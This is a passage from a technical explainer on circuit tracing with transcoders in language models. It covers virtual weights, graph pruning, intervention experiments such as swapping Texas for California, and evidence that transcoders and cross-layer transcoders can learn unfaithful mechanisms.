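The two models can also diverge as soon as anything changes. If a researcher alters the residual stream at an early layer, the original's MLP layers compute new outputs from the altered vector. The copy's features also respond to the change, but its errors stay at their recorded values. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve with a formula that is exact at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

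### The size of an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left in the copy are the thresholds of the features. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. As in Dunefsky's method, the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Researchers call *w*<sub>s→t</sub> the virtual weight. Each unit of the activation *a*<sub>s</sub> changes the target's input by this amount. The input is the number that is compared with the target's threshold.

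To compute the virtual weight, we follow what the source writes until it reaches the target's encoder:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here **d**<sub>s</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and **e**<sub>t</sub> is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs from the source's layer ℓ<sub>s</sub> to the layer before the target's layer ℓ<sub>t</sub>. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position and layer to the target's.

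*J* is a sum over every linear path from the source to the target. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. No path goes through an MLP layer. If the source affects the target through a third feature, the graph shows that effect as two separate edges.

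Suppose the source is active on an earlier word than the target, so its output can reach the target only through attention. One head gives the earlier word an attention weight of 0.5, and the vector it delivers matches the target's encoder with strength 0.8, so this path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A second head has an attention weight of 0.25 and the same match, so it contributes 0.2. The virtual weight is the sum, 0.6. If the first head's attention weight were only 0.1 on another prompt, the virtual weight between the same two features would be 0.28. A virtual weight depends on the prompt except for the part that comes through the residual stream alone.

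Because everything between features is linear, the target's input is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose the target receives an edge from the source above, which has an activation of 2.0, another edge from a feature that inhibits the target, and a contribution from error nodes.

| Origin of the edge | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
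| Exciting feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Inhibiting feature | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.3 |
| **Target's input** | | | **1.3** |

If the target's threshold is 1.05, the target has an activation of 1.3. Without the errors, its input would be 1.0 and it would stay off, so the two features don't explain its activity on their own. Because of the threshold, a small change can also have a large effect. If the exciting feature's activation fell from 2.0 to 1.5, the target's input would be 1.0, and its activation would drop from 1.3 to zero.

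Earlier methods for finding such connections removed features one at a time and measured the change, or used rough approximations. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how freezing makes both unnecessary. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the target towards the input, gives the exact size of every edge into the target.

These thresholds are nonlinear steps that can single out particular combinations of inputs, but they belong to the transcoder. The original model has a threshold for a feature only if the feature happens to match one of its neurons.

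### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They invented the organisation, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. The model's vocabulary contains "dag" as a single token, with capitals marked separately, so the model chooses all three letters in one prediction.

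The graph has three main paths, which begin at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital" excite features labelled "say D_", which promote words starting with D. Features for "Analytics" excite a feature for an A in the second position, and features for "Group" excite one for the final G. The three paths lead to features labelled "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the token "dag". Other features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also raise that score.

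Each of the three words also has a direct edge to the output, representing information that attention heads carry to the end of the model without any feature in between. So the chain of features is only one of the graph's routes to the answer.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model must somehow detect that the N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method treats those attention patterns as fixed.

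The chain looks a lot like a short program, except that a programmer would probably write one rule that takes the first letter of any word. This graph instead has one connection from "Digital" to D and another from "Analytics" to A. One prompt can't show whether these connections are instances of a general rule or separate facts the model has learned about each word.

### What pruning and grouping leave out

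The full graph for this prompt would be unreadable. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The diagram with three paths comes from simplifying the full graph twice, once automatically and once by hand.

The automatic round is called pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If *A* is the table of these edges, a node's total influence on another, over paths of every length, is an entry in

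$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a setting that keeps 95% of the influence left 236.

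Pruning discards many weak contributions that may matter together. It also means the remaining edges may no longer add up to the target's input. If the algorithm removed the inhibiting edge in the example above, the remaining edges would add up to 1.5, although the target's input was 1.3.

The graph contains only active features, so it omits some causes even before pruning. A feature can matter because something kept it inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. When the model confidently answers a question about a famous person, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, and by default they don't appear in the graph.

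In the second round, researchers sort the remaining nodes by hand into groups called supernodes. Three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. They all excite the same later features, and only the word's initial D matters here, so the diagram shows them as one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

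A supernode can contain features with quite different meanings. In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Grouping discards such differences, along with the sizes of the individual edges inside each supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A box that the researcher labels "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. If the model has a single symbol for saying "during", no individual feature in this transcoder corresponds to it.

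Researchers who group features by hand may also see the patterns they hope to find. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues limited this risk in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by choosing labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing any features. They found the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

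### Tools and transcoders in late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for many open models, mostly with the library by Hanna and colleagues or through the website Neuronpedia. The table shows transcoder sets listed by PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, by McDougall and colleagues, and by Shabalin and Piotrowski. Sizes are in parameters, the numbers a model learns.

| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
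|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| Llama 3 | 1B and 8B | 1B |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | – |
| GPT-OSS | – | 20B |

Most of these sets are per-layer, because cross-layer transcoders need many more decoder vectors and take more compute to train. The compute required is falling for small models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (*CLT-Forge*, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight GPUs. With per-layer transcoders, the edge formula is the same except that each source feature writes to only one layer. McDougall and colleagues made both types of graph for Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and found, as Ameisen's group had, that cross-layer transcoders need fewer nodes to account for the same share of the influence.

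*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to models that take images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to image generators. Neuronpedia (2026) added a tool that also traces how attention patterns arise.

The method is less well established for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLP networks. Most leading open models are now of this type. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on them for now, because a transcoder would have to be impractically large.

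### What is true by construction

The copy always matches the original model on the prompt researchers build it for. The edges are always linear, and before pruning, the edges into a feature always add up to its input. These properties follow from freezing the nonlinear steps and adding the errors, so no experiment could contradict them.

The edges contain some information about the original model. The paths between features run through the model's own residual stream and attention heads, with the attention patterns it had on the prompt. As long as attention and normalisation stay fixed, adding the source's decoder vectors to the stream must change the stream's dot product with the target's encoder direction by the amount on the edge. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues warn that experiments are almost certain to confirm a direct connection between two features.

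The empirical claim is about what happens at the nodes. In the copy, the "say D_" features become active when their input passes a threshold, and they write the vectors that excite "say DAG". In the original model, the MLP layers may not respond to the "say D_" direction, or they may respond by writing something else. In either case, the edge from "Digital" to "say D_" would still have the right size, but the model would reach "DAG" in another way. To test this, researchers have to change the "Digital" features inside the original model and check whether the effect reaches "say DAG" and the final prediction.

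## Do changes to features alter the model as the graphs predict?

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", features for the word "Digital" excite "say D_" features, which promote a D, and those excite "say DA_" features, which promote "DA". To test whether the original model works this way, Ameisen and colleagues gave its "Digital" features the opposite of their usual activations. The "say D_" and "say DA_" features both became weaker. Doing the same to the "Analytics" features also weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts.

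Another step was harder to confirm. Reversing the single feature for an A in second position barely changed the score of "DAG". The change had an effect only when the feature was set to minus five times its usual activation.

### Changing a feature the model doesn't have

The original model contains neurons, not transcoder features, so researchers change a feature by changing its contribution to the MLP layer's output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of (1, 0.5), so that it contributes (2, 1). Researchers subtract (2, 1) from the real layer's output to remove the feature, or (4, 2) to reverse its contribution. The later layers then compute from the altered residual stream, and researchers use the transcoder's encoder to see which other features have become stronger or weaker.

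Cross-layer features complicate this because each one writes to many layers. If a researcher adds the change at every layer while the model runs, the feature's effect may count twice, because the change at layer 2 may already alter what the MLP at layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers and fix the MLP outputs there in advance, at their recorded values plus the feature's change. Only the MLP layers after that range can respond to the change. Attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.

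A direct connection is almost certain to pass such a test, so only the indirect effects are informative. If feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the score of a word, then the test of removing A is whether C and the word's score change. They will change as predicted only if the original MLP layers respond to the missing A in roughly the way the transcoder does. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and which the procedure can't guarantee.

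Researchers also have to judge how much to change a feature. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the model's answer, so researchers set them to negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that negative values are needed because the features capture only part of the mechanism, and the rest keeps working without them. That is plausible, but a feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so these experiments put the model in a state it may never otherwise enter.

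### From Texas to California

The best-known intervention concerns a question that seems to need two steps. Given a prompt ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes it as an open question whether models solve such tasks by combining the two steps.

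In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" excite "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so both explanations could be true.

They then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

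In the most telling experiment, the researchers inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features, which they had found in the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model has an intermediate state corresponding to Texas and that its later steps use it. After the intervention, whatever had produced the capital of Texas produced the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A rule that takes a U.S. state and returns its capital would do the same. If the intervention had merely damaged the computation, the model could have output almost anything.

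This result isn't conclusive, though. The California features came from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento", so some of them may encode a link to that city as well as the state. Making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would test this, since the answer should then be Los Angeles. Lindsey and colleagues also tried swapping in places that aren't US states. These swaps could also change the answer, but some needed a stronger injection, whereas a symbolic rule would not need more force for some symbols than for others. The researchers suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

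### How accurate are the predictions in general?

Case studies like this one come from the prompts on which the method worked well. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically.

In one test on 20 prompts, they removed the features in each prompt's graph one at a time and measured how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up the strength of all paths from one feature to another. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. It would be 1 if ranking the pairs of features by influence score and by measured effect gave the same order, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects will be large.

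The figure measures only whether the effects came in the predicted order, not whether their sizes were right. It also doesn't reflect their direction, because the influence scores have no sign and the researchers removed the sign from the measured changes to match. A feature that weakened another could therefore raise the correlation even if the graph showed it strengthening that feature. Some of the influence runs along direct connections, which an intervention is almost certain to confirm, so the correlation could well be lower for indirect effects alone.

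Another test compared the original 18-layer model with its local replacement model, the copy whose activity exactly matches the original's on one prompt. The researchers made the same small change to both models at one token position, then measured how each model's activity shifted at every later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4.

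Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The normalised error also depends on length. It is the squared length of the difference between the two shifts, divided by the squared length of the original's shift. Suppose the original's activity shifts by (10, 0) and the copy's by (8, 6). Both shifts have length 10, so the cosine similarity is 80/100 = 0.8. The difference is (−2, 6), so the normalised error is (4 + 36)/100 = 0.4. The copy reproduces 8 of the original's 10 units of movement, but it also moves 6 units in a perpendicular direction, in which the original doesn't move.

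That is the result after one layer. For changes to earlier features, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on where the researchers intervened. The discrepancies compound over further layers. The directions diverge gradually, while the sizes can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activity after a change and the copy keeps using the recorded scale.

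Using larger transcoders did not solve the problem in these tests. They reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their copies' responses to changes matched the original's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. The researchers conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". This is a serious weakness for the comparison with symbols, because the predictions are worst over long distances, and a chain such as the one from "Digital" to "DAG" runs through many layers.

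### Planning a word in advance

Later studies have applied interventions across many prompts and added controls. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model that has already selected "accountant" should output "an" rather than the more common "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. The two smallest models always produced "a".

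In the graphs, features for the planned word excited features that promote the right article, "a" or "an". The researchers wrote a rule for finding these planning features automatically, which left less room for choosing convenient ones. Setting the features to zero where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where it had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often get the article wrong. Neither change had much effect on prompts where the answer was "a". The graphs had suggested this difference, since more influence ran through the planning features when a model correctly predicted "an". Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

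They also tested whether the feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, by repeating the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features. This supports the graphs more strongly than a change in output alone would, because it tests the intermediate step.

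The evidence for longer plans was weaker. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes activates features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line that will end with it. Changing those features at the line break changed the last word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3 by suppressing the features for one rhyme and strengthening those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the features did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it didn't make it any more likely.

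### Removing a model's hesitation

Models trained to reason at length often write "Wait" and start checking an answer they have already reached. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by further training an ordinary one. The adapter is a transcoder that learns only the difference between the MLP layers before and after that training. It runs alongside the old MLP layers, and together they approximate the new ones.

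In one example, the model correctly works out that the answer to a competition problem is 70, and its most likely next word is "Wait". The attribution graph shows two main groups of adapter features behind this prediction, one that promotes words such as "wait" and "hmm" and one that responds to the formatting tokens around the user's question. The graph shows no significant path from the number 70, and no adapter feature seemed to check it. This suggests that the adapter features trigger hesitation without checking the answer, although the original parts of the model might still do some checking.

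The two groups contain 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the adapter's total. Removing them from the adapter cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and made responses about half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect.

Removing features that promote "wait" makes the word rarer, as expected. The way the formatting and hesitation features combine is more informative. The researchers added these features to a version of the reasoning model with the old MLP layers. The formatting features alone produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens, and the hesitation features alone produced 1.5. Together they restored the full rate of 5.5, so one group depends on the other, as in the graph.

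These results all come from the adapter, which is only a model of the reasoning model. Hu, Ward and colleagues therefore also subtracted the features' output from the reasoning model itself. Its responses became shorter too, though its accuracy fell somewhat more than the adapter's had. They subtracted only half the output, because subtracting all of it made the model incoherent. If the reasoning model contained exactly these features, subtracting their full output should have had much the same effect as removing them from the adapter, which didn't cause incoherence. The features therefore seem to capture a real mechanism in the reasoning model, but not its exact parts.

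### Correcting a step of arithmetic

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to detect reasoning mistakes. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, had the modified model solve problems step by step, and made a graph for each step. They then trained a separate classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using properties of the graphs, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

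The classifier rated an incorrect arithmetic step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 92% of the time, while the best method without graphs scored 76%. On school-level word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. But a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on the word problems, so it hadn't learned a general sign of faulty reasoning.

Such a classifier shows that the graphs contain information about errors, but not that the features cause them. To test whether they do, the researchers changed features in individual cases where the model made a mistake. When asked to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the second 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. When the researchers set only this feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct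 answer of 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

Changing a single feature redirected the calculation, which is impressive because most interventions need whole groups of features. But the experiment used a model whose MLP layers the researchers had already replaced with transcoders, so the features were certainly part of its computation. The original Llama might have made the same mistake for a different reason.

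### A direction can matter without being the unit

Even a successful intervention in the original model does not settle what the model's operations respond to. For example, a neuron might add two quantities, *x* and *y*, and output the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. If both are 0.8 on some prompt, the output is 0.6. Suppose a transcoder has a feature for *x*. Removing it reduces the sum to 0.8 and the neuron's output to zero. The neuron responds to the sum, so removing *y* would have the same effect, but removing only *x* makes it look as if the neuron responds to *x*.

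Raising *x* by 0.2 and lowering *y* by 0.2 would reveal this, because the neuron's output would stay at 0.6, whereas the output of a neuron that responded to *x* alone would change. Removing random features, as the planning and hesitation studies did, rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but not the possibility that the chosen features merely overlap with what the model uses.

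Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change several features together, try different layers and use the one with the largest effect. They mostly check whether later features go up or down, not by how much. Each of these choices makes the expected result easier to get. The graphs also make much finer predictions, about the effect of any one feature on any other, and those predictions are less accurate.

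A defender of the graphs can reply that a mechanism may be real even when nobody can predict its effects in detail, just as we know that pressing a brake pedal slows a car without knowing by how much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, for example, one set of paths works out the last digit of the answer and another works out its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit paths weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit still correct.

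The model also seemed to have added 9 to 9, which would explain the final 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 of 59 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The results are therefore consistent with the division into two sets of paths, but they contradict this explanation of the exact digit.

This reply succeeds as a defence of the coarse mechanisms, since it would be hard to explain "Sacramento" without some intermediate state for Texas. But the experiment supports a group of features that researchers put together for one prompt. Successes at this coarse level don't establish whether the individual features are the units of the computation.

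### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a formal standard for saying that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and proposes it as a common language for research on the mechanisms inside models. The standard requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. We can change the network's state, let the network finish and translate its result into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the state first, make the matching change to the algorithm's variable and let the algorithm finish. Both routes must give the same answer.

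An algorithm for adding three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, might compute an intermediate sum *P* = *a* + *b* and then the answer *Y* = *P* + *c*. Suppose a network's hidden layer contains two numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub> = *a* + *b* and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *c*, and the network outputs their sum. We map *h*<sub>1</sub> to *P*. On the input (1, 2, 3), *P* is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 0), *P* is 9. If we run the algorithm on the first input but set *P* to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network also outputs 12 if we run it on the first input but replace *h*<sub>1</sub> with its value from the second.

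Another network might compute *h*<sub>1</sub> = *a* + *c* and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *b*, and its output would also always be correct. But on (4, 5, 0) its *h*<sub>1</sub> is 4, and copying that into the first run gives 4 + 2 = 6, not 12. No other mapping from this layer would work, because *a* + *b* can't be recovered from *a* + *c* and *b*. The standard therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same output for every input.

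In general, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′, the standard requires that

$$N\left(x;\ h_P \leftarrow h_P(x')\right) = A\left(x;\ P \leftarrow P(x')\right)$$

Here *N* is the network's output, *A* is the algorithm's output, and *h*<sub>P</sub> is the part of the network's state that the mapping assigns to *P*. The arrow means that we replace a value from the run on *x* with the corresponding value from the run on *x*′. Swapping Texas for California is roughly one such check, with the U.S. state as the intermediate variable. Fully meeting the standard would require the model to give the right answer after every such swap. The attribution graphs meet it only approximately because their errors compound.

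The standard is also too weak if we allow arbitrarily complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every possible output can be produced from some state of each layer. The second adding network violates the first assumption, which is why no mapping could make it meet the standard. Where the assumptions hold, each layer's state identifies the whole input, so a complicated enough mapping can itself do the computation we were crediting to the network. It can compute the algorithm's output and select a state that makes the network produce it.

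They showed that this can happen in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the names' order. With a flexible, nonlinear mapping, the swaps had the effect the algorithm predicted almost every time, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear mapping came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. A flexible mapping failed when they tested it on names it hadn't been trained on.

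Transcoder features are much less open to this objection. Each one reads a single direction, applies a threshold and writes fixed vectors, so it has little capacity to solve a task itself. Researchers also don't train transcoders to confirm a particular algorithm. But they regain some freedom to fit the result when they choose the feature groups, layers and intervention strengths for each prompt. The failure on new names suggests making those choices on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

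Restricting the mapping also requires an assumption about how the model stores information. Sutter and colleagues found linear mappings more believable than nonlinear ones, but admitted they couldn't give a formal reason. Transcoders rest on a similar assumption, that MLP layers respond to a few directions at a time.

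## Does the transcoder compute in the same way as the layer it replaces?

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way, because its training compares only the two outputs. Similarly, two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods. One might swap neighbouring items until the list is in order, while the other splits the list, sorts each half and merges them. We couldn't tell from the sorted lists alone which program was running. Researchers call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it matches the layer's output and also produces it in the same way as the layer.

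In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that researchers, himself included, didn't appreciate how much changed when they moved from describing states to imitating computations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the edges of an attribution graph have no margin of error to account for the transcoder's mistakes.

### A feature for something the layer doesn't recognise

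To show that a transcoder can be unfaithful, Olah used a layer whose mechanism he knew. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If a number is −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. Most numbers in the training lists were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

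Olah then repeated one list, *p*, many times in the training data. This list had a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros everywhere else. The unchanged layer still processed each number separately, and nothing in it responded to *p* as a whole. But when *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected *p* and output *p*. Its features for the first three numbers also stopped responding to *p*.

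The sparsity penalty rewards this. In a smaller version with three nonnegative numbers, *p* is (1, 1, 1). A faithful transcoder has one feature per number, and all three are active on *p*. An unfaithful one could add a feature for *p* with the activation ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2), which is 1 on *p* and zero when only one number is above zero and that number is at most 2. Its feature for the first number could be ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.6*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.6*x*<sub>3</sub>), with the same pattern for the other two. On *p*, each of these three is ReLU(1 − 0.6 − 0.6) = ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so only the added feature is active.

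| Input | Layer's output | Unfaithful transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Suppose each number in the ordinary lists is above zero 5% of the time. The unfaithful transcoder then makes mistakes only when two or more numbers are above zero at once, which happens in less than 1% of those lists. This adds less than 0.006 to the average squared error. But the transcoder needs one active feature instead of three on the 5% of examples that are *p*, so it uses 0.1 fewer active features per example on average. The unfaithful version therefore has the lower training loss whenever the penalty for an active feature is more than about 0.06.

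Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. The transcoder memorised only when both were present, and how much it memorised depended on their product.

The text used to train transcoders for language models also contains repeated passages, such as software licences and famous quotations. A feature for one of these passages may correctly reflect the model, since language models do memorise some text. But the feature would look the same if only the transcoder had memorised the passage.

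### Comparing responses to small changes

On *p* itself, the layer and the unfaithful transcoder give the same output. They come apart when the input changes slightly. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the layer falls, but all three outputs of the transcoder do. The Jacobian is a table of such responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. At *p*, the two Jacobians are

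$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposed adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training objective, a method he calls Jacobian matching. Here that difference would be 6, because each of the six mismatched entries adds 1. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take too much computation, but researchers can instead compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small step in a random direction, which gives the right result on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the feature for *p*, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly off.

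A transcoder could pass this test without computing in the same way as the layer. A feature with very large weights and a very high threshold is rarely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can still have a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh form of the penalty reduces the advantage of using such features.

More basically, a perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, the layer's Jacobian will contain one strong response for that feature and about nine weak ones for the other things. Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore the weak responses because they are side effects of superposition. If he is right, it is unclear how closely the transcoder's Jacobian should match the layer's. He presented all of this as preliminary and deserving low confidence, but the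 counterexample needs no further evidence because the layer's mechanism is known.

He also gives a reason for optimism, which is that each transcoder has to reproduce the true residual stream after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same items in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. This is a good argument that a chain of transcoders doesn't carry out an entirely different algorithm from the model's. The argument is weaker within a layer, where thousands of neurons allow many possible mechanisms. It is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature that reads at layer 3 can help produce the output of layer 10 without responding to anything computed in between.

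### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, shows what this freedom can lead to. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

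$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines their results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *c* are true and *b* and *d* are false, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If *c* and *d* are both true, *g* falls to 0 and so does *i*.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the whole output. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A graph made from this transcoder would show the inputs producing the answer directly, with the intermediate results as a by-product. In the real network,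 the answer depends on the intermediate results, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network was also perfectly accurate, and it did capture the second step.

The sparsity penalty is again responsible. It penalizes a cross-layer feature for being active, but adds very little when the feature writes to additional layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features would count as 2. Because tanh levels off, the extra vector adds even less to the penalty when the feature is strongly active. One possible fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. The researchers hadn't tried this when they first published the work online, and a reader who had tried it informally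 on Qwen-3 models reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

The evidence for this bias in real language models is indirect. When the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, the cross-layer one often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer ones had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers. The per-layer transcoders' contribution built up steadily through the model.

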